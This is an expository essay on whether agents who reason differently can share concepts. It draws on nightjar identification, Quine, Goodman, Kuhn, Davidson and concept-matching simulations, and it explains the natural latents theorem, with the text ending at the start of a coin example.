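# When Agents Who Reason Differently Can Share Classes and Abstractions

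## What does it mean for two agents to share a class or an abstraction?

Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" broadly, for anything that forms beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a research team or a computer program. Every agent has to sort the world, treating some things as alike and ignoring most of the detail. Two agents who do this separately, from different evidence and for different purposes, may or may not end up with groupings that one can communicate to the other. Philosophers of language have long studied this as a problem of translation and meaning, and recently it has become a mathematical problem too. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) raises it for humans and AI systems, for people from different cultures, and for scientific concepts that have to carry over when a theory changes.

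Before asking when sharing succeeds, one has to settle what would count as success, and there is more than one reasonable answer.

### Two naturalists

One example is the nightjar, a bird of heaths and forest clearings. eBird's *Eurasian Nightjar* describes a nocturnal bird with plumage like dead leaves that people seldom see by chance. They usually detect it by its loud churring song at dusk.

Iris has learned the class "nightjar" mainly by sight. She has handled museum skins and found birds roosting on the ground, and she knows the mottled brown back and the white patches on the male's wings. Otto has learned it only by sound. He has never seen a nightjar, but he walks the heath at night with a recorder and knows the male's long churring call.

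Iris and Otto differ in their *epistemics*, meaning an agent's prior beliefs, the evidence it can get, and the way it draws conclusions from that evidence. Iris starts out expecting birds that look alike to belong together, gets feathers and measurements as evidence, and compares a new bird with a drawer of specimens. Otto starts out expecting birds of one kind to sing alike, gets sound as evidence, and compares a new bird with a folder of recordings.

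A *class* is a group of things that an agent treats as alike for some purpose. When Otto wants to know whether the heath has any nightjars, he treats all churring males as alike. When he maps territories, he distinguishes the males by the rate and length of the pulses in their songs, which vary enough to tell one male from another.

An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a thing or group of things and drops the rest. For example, the note "Nightjar, churring, ten o'clock, by the birches" leaves out the pulse rate of the call, so nobody can later tell from it which male was calling.

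Otto never observes a bird's species. He hears songs, and he explains why tonight's song sounds so much like last night's by supposing that the same species produced both. Species is therefore a *latent variable* in his model, an unobserved quantity that the model uses to explain observations. It is latent for Iris too, because even with a skin in her hand she sees feathers, not the species. Wentworth and Lorell's stock example is a simpler case, a die whose bias nobody observes but which explains the run of rolls.

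### Four grades of sharing

Whether Iris and Otto share the class depends on what a concept is, and philosophers disagree about that. *Concepts* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers three main views. On the first, a concept is a mental representation, and two people share it when each has an instance of the same type, much as two speakers can each utter the word "chair". On the second, a concept is an ability, so having the concept CAT might amount to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. On the third, a concept is a sense, an abstract meaning that presents its object in a particular way, so "Eric Blair" and "George Orwell" differ in sense although they name the same man.

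The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has a test for senses. Two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Iris and Otto have distinct concepts by this test, because "the bird that churrs is the bird that looks like dead leaves" could be news to either of them. On the ability view they look much closer, since both can tell a nightjar from an owl. It seems more useful to split the question than to pick a winner among these views. There are at least four things "sharing" could mean:

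- *Same members*: the agents pick out the same things.
- *Translation*: someone who has one agent's concept can compute the other's from it.
- *Same inferences*: on learning that a thing belongs to the class, the agents draw the same conclusions about it.
- *Equal understanding*: the agents know equally well why those conclusions hold and where they give out.

Even giving two classes the same members requires care. Female nightjars hardly ever sing, so if Otto's class is "birds that churr", it leaves out most of the females. His class matches Iris's only if he means the kind of bird that churrs, including its silent females. The European mole cricket also makes a very similar noise, so Otto would include an insect if he were careless.

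Suppose Otto is careful, and he and Iris agree about every bird on the heath. Membership is a yes or a no, so his answer about any bird can stand in for hers. Agreeing on membership is not enough when a concept holds more information than that. Iris's summary of a nightjar includes how pale it is, which varies across the bird's range, while Otto's includes the pulse rate of its song. They pick out exactly the same birds, but nobody could work out from Otto's notebook how pale a bird was.

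Translation can also work in only one direction. The nightjars of the *Caprimulgus macrurus* complex, a group of close relatives spread from Pakistan to Australia, look very much alike. In 1977 the ornithologist Mees, who worked mainly from museum skins, put the whole group into one species. Sangster and Rozendaal (2004), in *Systematic notes on Asian birds. 41*, then analysed 109 sound recordings and found six groups, each recognisable by ear. Anyone who knows which of the six a bird belongs to can work out Mees's label for it, but Mees's label alone isn't enough to identify the group. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about when an agent can count on translation, whatever concepts the other agent uses.

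Two agents' labels can translate perfectly into each other and still lead the agents to different conclusions. In *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, Zaccarini and Masolo imagine a man who believes in the Greek gods and reliably says, just before it rains, that Zeus is in a bad mood. His neighbour thinks the world is a simulation in which Zeus doesn't exist. The neighbour can still learn to expect rain from the remark, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the speaker is a person or a barometer. The two can coordinate on the weather, but they would presumably disagree about whether a sacrifice to Zeus might help.

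Two agents can have words that translate into each other without loss and still expect different things of what the words name. The nightjar genus *Caprimulgus*, meaning "goat-milker", is named after an old belief that the bird sucked goats at night and dried up their milk. Suppose Otto learned about the bird from a goatherd who believed this. His "goatsucker" and Iris's "nightjar" translate into each other without loss. But when he hears the bird churring beside the pen, he expects a goat to be dry in the morning, while Iris, who knows that the bird eats moths and beetles, does not.

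Sharing a class or an abstraction can't require two agents to agree on every inference they draw with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers a related objection to the "theory theory", the view that a concept gets its content from its role in a person's whole theory of the subject. No two people hold quite the same theory, so on this view it is hard to see how two people could have the same concept, or how one person could keep a concept while learning more. Defining sharing by inferences raises the same problem unless the definition specifies which inferences matter. For a survey of breeding birds, Iris and Otto need to agree about when and where nightjars nest, but they can disagree about goats.

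The four grades are not strictly ordered, either. Zaccarini and Masolo point out that people who agree on every sentence of a theory may still use those sentences to describe different states of the world. Suppose Iris and Otto memorize the same chapter on nightjars, but Otto thinks mole crickets are nightjars. They will endorse all the same sentences beginning "nightjars are" and draw all the same conclusions from them, even though Otto applies them to insects.

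Equal understanding is the hardest to pin down, because differences in understanding usually don't show. Iris and Otto both infer from a churr that the bird is a male, and they are nearly always right. But in July 2005, a recordist in County Wexford, Ireland, taped a female churring quietly while a male churred in the distance. *Nearer to God than Godlingston*, a chapter from The Sound Approach, a publisher of bird-sound guides, describes this as a rarely heard sound, and its writer knew of no other published recording. Iris learned the rule from a book and would have written down two males. Otto knows what a full territorial song sounds like, so he would at least have wondered about the weak one. For most purposes, it is enough for Iris to rely on people like Otto and use the word as they do, which philosophers call deference.

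### Salient classes and type-carrying classes

This section uses two more terms, with working definitions chosen for convenience. A class is *salient* if it stands out enough for different agents to pick it when given a few examples or hints. A class is *type-carrying* if someone who receives it learns from it what sort of thing it applies to and what follows from membership.

Ordinary language learning must depend heavily on salience. As Wentworth and Lorell observe, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word.

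A class can easily be salient even if membership in it reveals almost nothing else about a thing. If you show a child a roosting nightjar, a brown moth and a dead oak leaf side by side and ask for another one of those, the child will bring something mottled and brown. But you can't tell from a thing's membership in this class whether it is alive.

The nightjar *Caprimulgus ritae* is a real example of the converse case. King, Sangster and colleagues (2024) described it as a seventh member of the *macrurus* complex in *A new species of nightjar (Caprimulgus) from Timor and Wetar*. A naturalist told only that it is a species of nightjar can infer that it is a bird, is active at night, catches insects and very likely has its own song, so the class is type-carrying. But the class was not salient to people who worked with skins. From 1901 onwards, ornithologists assigned the few museum specimens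 to one or another of three species.

King and colleagues tested how well songs and body measurements separate the species. They trained a statistical classifier on birds of known species, leaving each bird out of the training data before classifying it. Using songs, the classifier assigned 99.3% of 150 birds to the correct species out of seven. Using body measurements, it classified 82.7% of males and 65% of females correctly.

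These percentages are not directly comparable, since the body measurements covered only 52 males in four groups and 20 females in three. If anything, the comparison overstates how well the body measurements did. Of the 52 males, 44 belonged to *C. macrurus*, so labelling every male *macrurus* would have been about 85% accurate, better than using the measurements. The same rule would also have scored 85% on the females. With groups this small and uneven (one contained a single bird), the body results show very little either way, whereas the song result is hard to explain away.

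Salience therefore depends on how observers get their information and what they already know. *C. ritae* would be obvious to Otto because its song lasts about 0.07 seconds and comes in rapid bursts, a pattern that King and colleagues found in no other species of the complex. All About Birds' *Buff-collared Nightjar Identification* also recommends identifying that American species by voice. Sangster and Rozendaal give a plausible reason for relying on song: nightjar plumage seems adapted more for camouflage than for communication, while the birds use song to recognise one another. A hint can also change what stands out. Someone who knows from the recordings that the Timor and Wetar birds are a separate species can re-examine the specimens and find that their wings and tails are shorter than those of any *C. macrurus* that King and colleagues measured.

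### Measuring how much one label leaves open

Translation between real agents is rarely exact, but we can use information theory to measure how inexact it is. Suppose eight equally common species of nightjar live in a region.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no question removes when it splits the possibilities into equal halves. Identifying a bird as one of eight equally common species takes three such questions (eight to four, four to two, two to one), so the entropy is 3 bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. If one species made up half of all the birds and the other seven shared the rest equally, the entropy would fall to about 2.4 bits, because guessing the most common species would be right half the time.

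*Conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. Suppose the eight species share four calls, with two species to each call. When Otto hears a call, two candidates remain, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If half of the calls identified a single species and the other half left two candidates, the conditional entropy would be the average of 0 and 1 bits, or half a bit.

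*Mutual information* is this difference, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. It is the same in the other direction. The four calls are equally common, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which call a bird has, and knowing the species removes all of it.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares two sets of probabilities for the same thing. It measures the average number of extra bits needed when relying on one set, Q, while the other, P, is correct. The formula is D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). After the call, the correct probabilities are one half for each of two species. Iris missed the call and still gives one eighth to each of the eight. Her probabilities for the two remaining species are too low by a factor of four, so the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Iris's probabilities were correct and Otto's were the ones relied on,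 the divergence would be infinite, because Otto has ruled out six species that would turn up regularly. The result depends on which agent's beliefs come first, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Now suppose Iris, who is holding the bird, writes down its exact species, while Otto writes down its call. The conditional entropy of his label given hers is zero, so he can compute his from hers, but the conditional entropy of her label given his is 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy to measure approximate translation. One agent's latent variable is nearly a function of the other's when its conditional entropy given the other's is small. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model falls short of the conditions that their theorems require.

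Conditional entropy can be small even when a translation fails on every rare case. Suppose that one churring nightjar in a hundred were female (an invented figure). The uncertainty about a bird's sex, given that it churrs, would be only about 0.08 bits, but translating "churring" as "male" would be wrong for every churring female. Conditional entropy also doesn't measure differences in what agents infer from their labels. It is zero in both directions between the goatherd's label and Iris's, yet only the goatherd infers that the milk is at risk.

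## Why might agents who make the same predictions have different concepts?

Iris and the goatherd disagree about something they can check. If the goats keep giving milk after a night of churring, the goatherd has a reason to change his mind. But suppose two agents agree about everything they observe. Several twentieth-century philosophers gave reasons to doubt that such agents must have the same concepts and differ at most in their choice of words.

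Agreement in practice is little evidence that two people share the same concepts. *Word and Object* (1960), by the philosopher W. V. Quine, gives an example about old American nickels, which had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice and an expert both believe that every Indian nickel is a buffalo nickel. If they saw a coin with the Indian on the front and something else on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert would conclude that the coin is a fake. If no such coin ever turns up, they will agree about nickels all their lives. Quine's better-known example is more worrying, because no possible observation would reveal a difference.

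### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

A linguist is studying a language that nobody can interpret for him. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". To check, he asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and the speaker assents when there is a rabbit and dissents when there isn't. Suppose the match is perfect. Quine's argument then runs as follows:

1. The word "gavagai" might be true of whole rabbits, of brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or of rabbit parts that are still attached to the rest.
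2. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so the speaker would give the same answers in every case.
3. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part.
4. So the speaker's answers and gestures don't determine what the word is true of.

Quine argues that a linguist can always keep an odd translation of "gavagai" by adjusting his translations of identity, plurals and so on. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A speaker should say yes if "gavagai" means a whole rabbit and no if it means a rabbit part. But to ask this, the linguist has to know which expression in the language means "is the same as". If he translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", a yes is also compatible with "gavagai" meaning a part.

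*Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises Quine's conclusion as the claim that there is no fact of the matter about reference. Quine is not suggesting that the speaker may secretly be thinking of rabbit stages. He accepts that the whole sentence "Gavagai" means that a rabbit is there, but he denies that sharing a sentence implies sharing a class. A rabbit is not the same thing as one of its stages, so two agents can give identical answers without having classes with the same members.

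For most purposes the difference doesn't matter. The conditional entropy between "a rabbit is here" and "a rabbit stage is here" is zero in both directions, and two hunters who differed only in this way would catch the same number of rabbits. That seems a good reason to want a standard of sharing that ignores such differences. But the equivalence doesn't explain why the linguist wrote "rabbit". According to Quine, he took it for granted that the speaker was enough like him to have a short word for rabbits and no short word for their stages. That is a reasonable guess about another human being, but a less safe one about an agent with very different epistemics.

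### Theories that no observation can separate

Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) discusses the same problem for whole theories. Two theories are empirically equivalent when every possible observation counts equally for or against both.

Sometimes such theories differ only in wording. In Riemannian geometry, all straight lines meet, while in Euclidean geometry some never meet, and the surface of a sphere contains no straight lines. The conflict disappears if "straight line" in the Riemannian theory means what a Euclidean calls a great circle, a circle that cuts the sphere in half.

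The mathematician Henri Poincaré gave an example that is harder to dismiss. One physicist believes that space is infinite and that rigid bodies keep their size as they move. Another believes that space is a finite sphere and that all bodies, including rulers, shrink as they move away from its centre. With the right law of shrinkage, the two physicists predict the same result for every measurement. But the second has a concept of "the centre of space", and the first has no equivalent.

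Translation works in only one direction here, as it did with Mees's nightjars. The believer in finite space can undo the shrinkage and compute every distance her colleague would assign, but he can't work out where she puts the centre, because his theory treats every point alike. An agent can therefore have a concept that plays no part in its predictions, and other agents can't acquire that concept just by agreeing with those predictions.

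The argument establishes that observation alone needn't lead agents to the same concepts, but not that agents who also prefer simple theories will often end up with different ones. Poincaré's finite space seems contrived beside the infinite one, and a physicist who cared about simplicity would drop the centre. Quine described irreconcilable rival theories of the whole world as a thought experiment, and he wavered over whether to call both of them true.

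### Green and grue

Quine's examples assume that all the evidence is available. Real agents have to form classes from a small part of it, and Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) argues that this part fits too many classes.

Goodman invented the word "grue", whose definition depends on a chosen time, here the start of 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colors swapped.

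| Emerald | In ordinary words | In Goodman's words |
|---|---|---|
| Examined in 2025, looks as emeralds always have | green | grue |
| First examined in 2031, looks the same | green | bleen |
| First examined in 2031, looks like a sapphire | blue | grue |

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If a generalisation gains support from its observed instances, then "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally supported. But they imply different colours for emeralds first examined from 2030 onwards. So an agent can't use the observations and this rule alone to choose between the two classes.

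Which words look simple depends on the words one starts with. Most people object to "grue" because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could make the same objection to "green", which he would have to define as "grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen".

The two vocabularies needn't produce different predictions. A grue-speaker who expects new emeralds to be grue until 2030 and bleen afterward expects exactly what everyone else expects, and anyone who knows when a stone was first examined can translate between the two vocabularies without losing information. Their predictions diverge when both agents learn from examples in the most natural way, by extending the label they already have, because each agent's concepts then determine what it expects next.

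Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This may explain why English speakers agree, but it helps much less with two agents who have separate histories, since each could have entrenched a different word. Quine later appealed to natural kinds, and David Lewis to the idea that some properties are more natural than others.

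### Planets that overlap

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that actual scientists had been in this position. His early work called rival theories "incommensurable", which many readers took to mean that nobody could compare them. McDonough (2003) traces how Kuhn narrowed the claim over the last fifteen years of his career, until it was mainly about kind terms, the words a science uses to sort its subject matter.

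Kuhn gives the planets as an example. For Ptolemy, the planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars, including the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. For Copernicus, they were the bodies that go around the Sun, which added the Earth and removed the Sun and the Moon. Both classes include Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, but neither class contains the other.

Suppose someone picks one of these eight bodies at random. There are about 0.54 bits of uncertainty about whether Ptolemy would call it a planet. Knowing whether Copernicus would call it one only reduces this to 0.49. So within the solar system, the one place where the two men disagreed, one "planet" is almost useless as a guide to the other. (Adding a thousand fixed stars, which neither man called planets, would make the two words look far closer.)

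Kuhn's "no-overlap principle" rules out adding a word for Copernicus's class of planets to a Ptolemaic astronomer's vocabulary. Under this principle, two kind terms in the same vocabulary can't share members unless one kind contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". Kind terms come with expectations about their members, so if Mars belonged to both kinds of planet, the astronomer would have to expect it to circle the Earth and also to circle the Sun. Kuhn's *The Road since Structure* (1990) concludes that each community can make meaningful statements that the other cannot express even in principle, but only in the local areas where their taxonomies differ.

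Kuhn didn't think that this prevented understanding. A historian can learn Ptolemy's vocabulary as a second language and keep it apart from her own. Kuhn called this language learning and distinguished it from translation. The distinction is subtle, because the historian can also list Ptolemy's planets in modern English. But her list doesn't convey the expectation that everything on it moves in the same sort of way. In terms of the grades of sharing, it matches the members of Ptolemy's class but not the inferences he drew from membership.

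Sankey, in *Taxonomic incommensurability*, suggests that scientific realists, who think science aims at truth about a world independent of our theories, can accept most of this. That seems right for the planets, because Ptolemy and Copernicus were sorting the same bodies and we can state exactly where they differed.

### Could there be an untranslatable scheme?

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, noticed that defenders of incommensurability easily explain the conceptual differences they have in mind. Kuhn, for example, describes the science before a revolution perfectly well in the language used after the revolution. Davidson thought this pointed to a confusion in the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of categories that gives form to experience.

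Davidson starts by treating a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that translate into one another. An entirely different scheme would then be a language that we couldn't translate at all. We would need some reason to call it a language, and one possible reason is that it organises the world. Davidson replies that one can only organise something that has parts. You can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it makes no sense to arrange the closet and leave its contents alone. If the speakers are organising objects that we can pick out too, their language has a lot in common with ours.

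The other answer is that the language fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he doesn't think we understand what that means. To write a sentence like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" about a foreign language, we have to put a translation on the right-hand side. Our grasp of truth in another language therefore depends on translation, so the idea of a true but untranslatable scheme has no content.

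Davidson's argument depends mostly on this last step. An opponent can say that he has shown only that we could never identify an untranslatable language, not that there couldn't be one. Davidson considers a version of this worry in which we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He replies that if a Saturnian seemed to be telling us that he could translate Plutonian, we would start to doubt our translation of Saturnian. We might, but our doubts wouldn't settle whether the Plutonians were speaking a language.

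Davidson argues differently against partial failure. A friend sees a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the second mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. An interpreter has to work out his beliefs and meanings together, and can only begin by assuming that he is right about most things, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Davidson argues that when a difference remains, no principle or evidence can force us to attribute it to concepts rather than beliefs. We would face the same choice if Otto called a mole cricket a nightjar.

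Even if all this is right, much of the case against sharing still holds. Davidson accepts that one language may have a predicate that nothing in another language matches, provided that enough of the rest translates for us to see the gap. Kuhn's later view requires no more than that. Davidson also sets aside cases in which translation works in only one direction, such as Poincaré's. Charity can't settle what "gavagai" means, because the speaker comes out right about everything whether he is talking about rabbits or their stages. Nor does Davidson conclude that everyone shares one scheme, since he says that claim makes no sense if it makes no sense to call schemes different.

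### If every belief matters, can anyone share a concept?

Davidson's interpreter relies on a large background of agreement. Meaning holism faces the same difficulty as the theory theory, that even a small disagreement may be fatal, because holists think that a concept gets its content from its place among other concepts. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's example was "mutton", which doesn't cover living sheep because English already has "sheep" for those. If "mutton" vanished, its neighbours would take over its content. Taken to the limit, the view leads to an argument against all sharing:

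1. The content of a concept depends on all of its links, direct and indirect, to the agent's other concepts.
2. Any two agents differ in some of their beliefs, and so in some of these links.
3. A difference in any link changes the content of every concept connected to it.
4. So no two agents share any concept.

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) gives the example of Joan, who knows that mushrooms grow from spores, and John, who thinks they grow from seeds. By this argument, John has no concept of a mushroom that Joan could correct.

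The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as a refutation of holism, because he required any theory of concepts to explain their "publicity", meaning that more than one person can have the very same concept. One could try to meet this requirement by saying that only some links matter, such as the link between "bachelor" and "unmarried". But that requires a principled way to separate links that give a word its meaning from links that merely record what people believe, and Quine had persuaded many philosophers that no such way exists.

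In *Holism* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against the common reply that Joan's and John's concepts need only be similar, not identical. Fodor returned to the issue in *Concepts* (1998) with an example about George Washington. Suppose your concept of Washington is similar to mine because we share many beliefs about him. If those beliefs are literally the same, then we share some contents exactly, and the explanation still relies on identity. If they are only similar, then we have explained similar concepts by similar beliefs, and we still don't know what similarity of content is. Theories that count shared features face the same problem, because they need an account of when two people have the same feature in mind.

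### Matching concepts by their relations alone

The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky answered Fodor with a computer simulation. They wanted to know whether an observer could match Joan's concepts with John's without assuming that the two had any concept, belief or feature in common. Their program, ABSURDIST, receives only the distances among Joan's concepts and the distances among John's, without the concepts' names. A short distance means that the person finds two things similar.

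For every possible pair, one concept from each system, the program keeps a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it matches them. All the numbers start near 0.5. At each step the program adjusts a pair according to its net input:

N = αE + βR − χI

E is outside evidence that the two concepts match, such as a shared label, and its weight α was zero in the main tests. R is support from relations. Joan's "mushroom" and John's "mushroom" gain support if they lie at similar distances from other concepts, and each comparison of distances counts for more when the program already matches the two other concepts involved. The similarity of two distances D₁ and D₂ is e^(−|D₁ − D₂|), which equals 1 when the distances are the same. I is competition from rival pairs, which pushes the program towards matching each concept with only one other. The pair's number rises when N is positive and falls when N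 is negative. After 4,000 steps, any pair above 0.55 counts as a match.

To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random in a plane, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and treated them as one person's concepts. They copied the points and shifted each one slightly at random to make the second person's concepts. They ran the program 1,000 times for each combination of system size and noise, and counted how often it matched every concept correctly.

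At a noise level of 0.3%, the program matched all the concepts correctly less than half the time with three concepts, 74% of the time with five, and 92% of the time with fifteen. More concepts can help because each one gives the others another relation by which to identify them. At 0.6% noise this advantage was gone, and the program succeeded 23% of the time with three concepts and 17% with fifteen. Guessing would match three concepts correctly about 17% of the time, so the program was barely better than chance there. With fifteen concepts it was still far better than chance, since guessing would almost never match them all.

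The program also worked when the two systems had different concepts. In one example, it found a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven. In another, each system had four concepts, three of which had counterparts in the other system. The program matched those three and left the fourth unmatched. Joan and John would be in this position if only she had heard of truffles and only he had heard of morels.

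This is a good answer to the argument from holism. Every concept in the simulation depends entirely on its relations to the others, and no two systems with noise have quite the same relations, but there is still a best match. Goldstone and Rogosky say that people need correspondence, which is weaker than Fodor's identity but stronger than similarity. John's "alligator" may be similar to Joan's "crocodile", but the two don't correspond, because John's "crocodile" is a better match for hers.

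This answer to Fodor is less complete because the program assumes that a distance of 7 means the same in Joan's system as in John's, and that both sets of distances measure the same relation. The agents must therefore still share a measuring scale, though they need not have the same concepts.

The noise was also very small. If the percentages refer to the range of the scales, 0.6% is a typical shift of 6 points on a 1,000-point scale, and people's judgements of similarity surely differ by more than that. The method may be so sensitive to noise partly because of its formula for comparing distances, whose value drops from 1 to 0.05 when two distances differ by only 3 units. A formula whose value drops more slowly might do better, but we can't tell from these results how much real people could disagree before such a method failed.

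The simulation also guarantees that a correct matching exists, because one system is a copy of the other. Two agents who divided up the world independently might have no such matching. And relations can't distinguish concepts whose positions are perfectly symmetrical. If three concepts are all equally far apart, every way of matching them fits equally well. Random points almost never form such patterns, but real systems of concepts might.

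A match also doesn't show what the concepts are about, as Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge. Rabbit stages presumably resemble hare stages about as much as rabbits resemble hares. The program would therefore match "gavagai" with "rabbit" whether "gavagai" meant rabbits or rabbit stages, which leaves Quine's problem unsolved.

Outside evidence makes the matching much more reliable. With fifteen concepts and 0.6% noise, the program got 31% of individual matches right on average. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave it one correct pair at the start. If that had fixed only the pair itself, the average would have risen to at most 35.6%, but it rose far more, because each correct match helps the program match neighbouring concepts. In another test, with ten concepts, relations alone worked better than comparing the concepts' absolute positions, and giving equal weight to both worked best. *Connecting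 concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) developed this combination further, and later researchers have compared people's similarity judgements with those of trained networks. If Joan and John can both point to a single mushroom, that may help them match "spore" and "truffle" as well as "mushroom".

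## When can one agent's abstraction be recovered from another's?

Goldstone and Rogosky's program looks for the best match between two systems of concepts, but nothing guarantees that a good match exists. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be sure, before learning anything about another agent's concepts, that the other agent has enough information to work out one of the first agent's concepts. Their September 2025 theorem answers this for latent variables. It assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, which is the situation that worried Quine.

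### Two agents who expect the same observations

Suppose a valley has four equally common species of nightjar, each with its own song and its own plumage. Every night a recorder and a camera capture the same male. Call the recording X₁ and the photograph X₂. Iris and Otto have both studied years of these records by now, and they agree about how likely each recording is to come with each photograph:

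P_Iris(X₁, X₂) = P_Otto(X₁, X₂)

They also agree to treat the recording and the photograph as two separate observations. They can disagree about everything else, including goats.

A recording is a good guide to the photograph that goes with it, and Iris and Otto explain this differently. Iris explains it by the bird's species. Otto never learned the species, but he knows the individual males, so he explains it by which male turned up. The theorem requires each explanation to account for the whole connection between the two observations. This is *mediation*. A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, for all their values,

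P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, someone who already knows Λ can't predict the photograph any better by hearing the recording. Species mediates if song and plumage vary independently within each species. If paler males of a species sang faster, species wouldn't mediate, because the recording would still be a clue to the bird's colour to someone who knew its species.

The other condition is *redundancy*, here in the strong sense that each observation alone determines the latent variable:

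Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle, which one can tell from any small patch of it in a picture. Species is redundant in the valley because one expert can name it from the recording and another from the photograph, and they always agree. It wouldn't be redundant for the *macrurus* complex, whose members look too much alike to tell apart in a photograph.

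A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated chunks of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk is almost no help in predicting the other.

The two observations can also be far apart in time. Suppose a goat lives in one of two fenced fields, and X₁ and X₂ are its positions today and in a month. Either position reveals the field. Today's position reveals almost nothing else about where the goat will be in a month, so the field is at least approximately a natural latent.

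### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem is that if Iris's latent variable is natural and Otto's mediates, anyone who knows the value of Otto's can compute hers. The proof is short when there are two observations and no approximation. Take any value o of Otto's latent variable and any value v of Iris's, and let p be the probability, given o, that f₁(X₁) = v.

1. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. So, given o, the probability that both equal v is also p.
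2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given o. So the probability that both equal v is p × p.
3. Therefore p = p², and p is either 0 or 1.
4. This is true of every v, so for each o exactly one v has probability 1. Otto's value fixes Iris's.

Suppose Otto knew which male had turned up but still thought two species equally likely. On nights when that male came, the recording would indicate the first species half the time, and so, independently, would the photograph. The two would then disagree on half of those nights. But they never disagree, so Otto can't be unsure of the species once he knows which male came.

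Otto's model can assign probabilities to Iris's latent variable even though he has never heard of it, because her variable is a function of the recording and his model already includes recordings.

Real latent variables meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the bits of uncertainty about Iris's latent variable that remain after one observes X₁ alone and X₂ alone. Let ε_med be the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once one knows Otto's latent variable. Then

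H(Λ_Iris | Λ_Otto) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Given Otto's latent variable, the uncertainty about Iris's is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med. Learning X₁ as well would leave at most ε₁ bits of it. The rest is information that X₁ contains about Iris's latent variable. X₂ also determines that variable to within ε₂ bits, so X₁ and X₂ share all but at most ε₂ bits of this information. Since they share at most ε_med bits given Otto's latent variable, X₁ can remove at most ε₂ + ε_med bits of the uncertainty.

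The theorem also shows that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, because one can compute it from every other mediator, and the largest redundant variable, because one can compute every other redundant variable from it. If Iris and Otto both use natural latents for the same two observations, each can compute the other's latent from their own, so the two variables differ only in their labels. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post, shows that this uniqueness survives small errors, where one variable counts as determined by another if it has little entropy conditional on the other.

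### Why a weaker condition won't do

Wentworth and Lorell prove that only a redundant latent variable can give Iris this guarantee, by considering two very unhelpful choices Otto could make.

Otto could use the recording, X₁, as his latent variable. It is always a legitimate mediator because, as *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) points out, X₁ is constant once one knows its value, and a constant is independent of everything. So if Iris wants a guarantee that covers every possible Otto, her latent variable must be a function of the recording. Otto could also use the photograph, so her latent variable must be a function of the photograph too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

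The argument assumes that Iris's latent variable mediates. Without that assumption, she could trivially get her guarantee with a latent variable that always has the same value, such as "it's a bird". Anyone can compute that, but it explains nothing about which songs go with which feathers.

The necessity half of the theorem seems to me less important in practice than the sufficiency half.

An agent who keeps the whole recording as its explanation hasn't summarised anything, and few real agents work that way. If Iris knew that Otto preferred compact explanations, more of her concepts might be recoverable from his. The proof shows only that she can't count on this when she knows only his predictions.

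### Carol's coins

Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with numbers. Carol has a coin whose bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, which is the median of the flips. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

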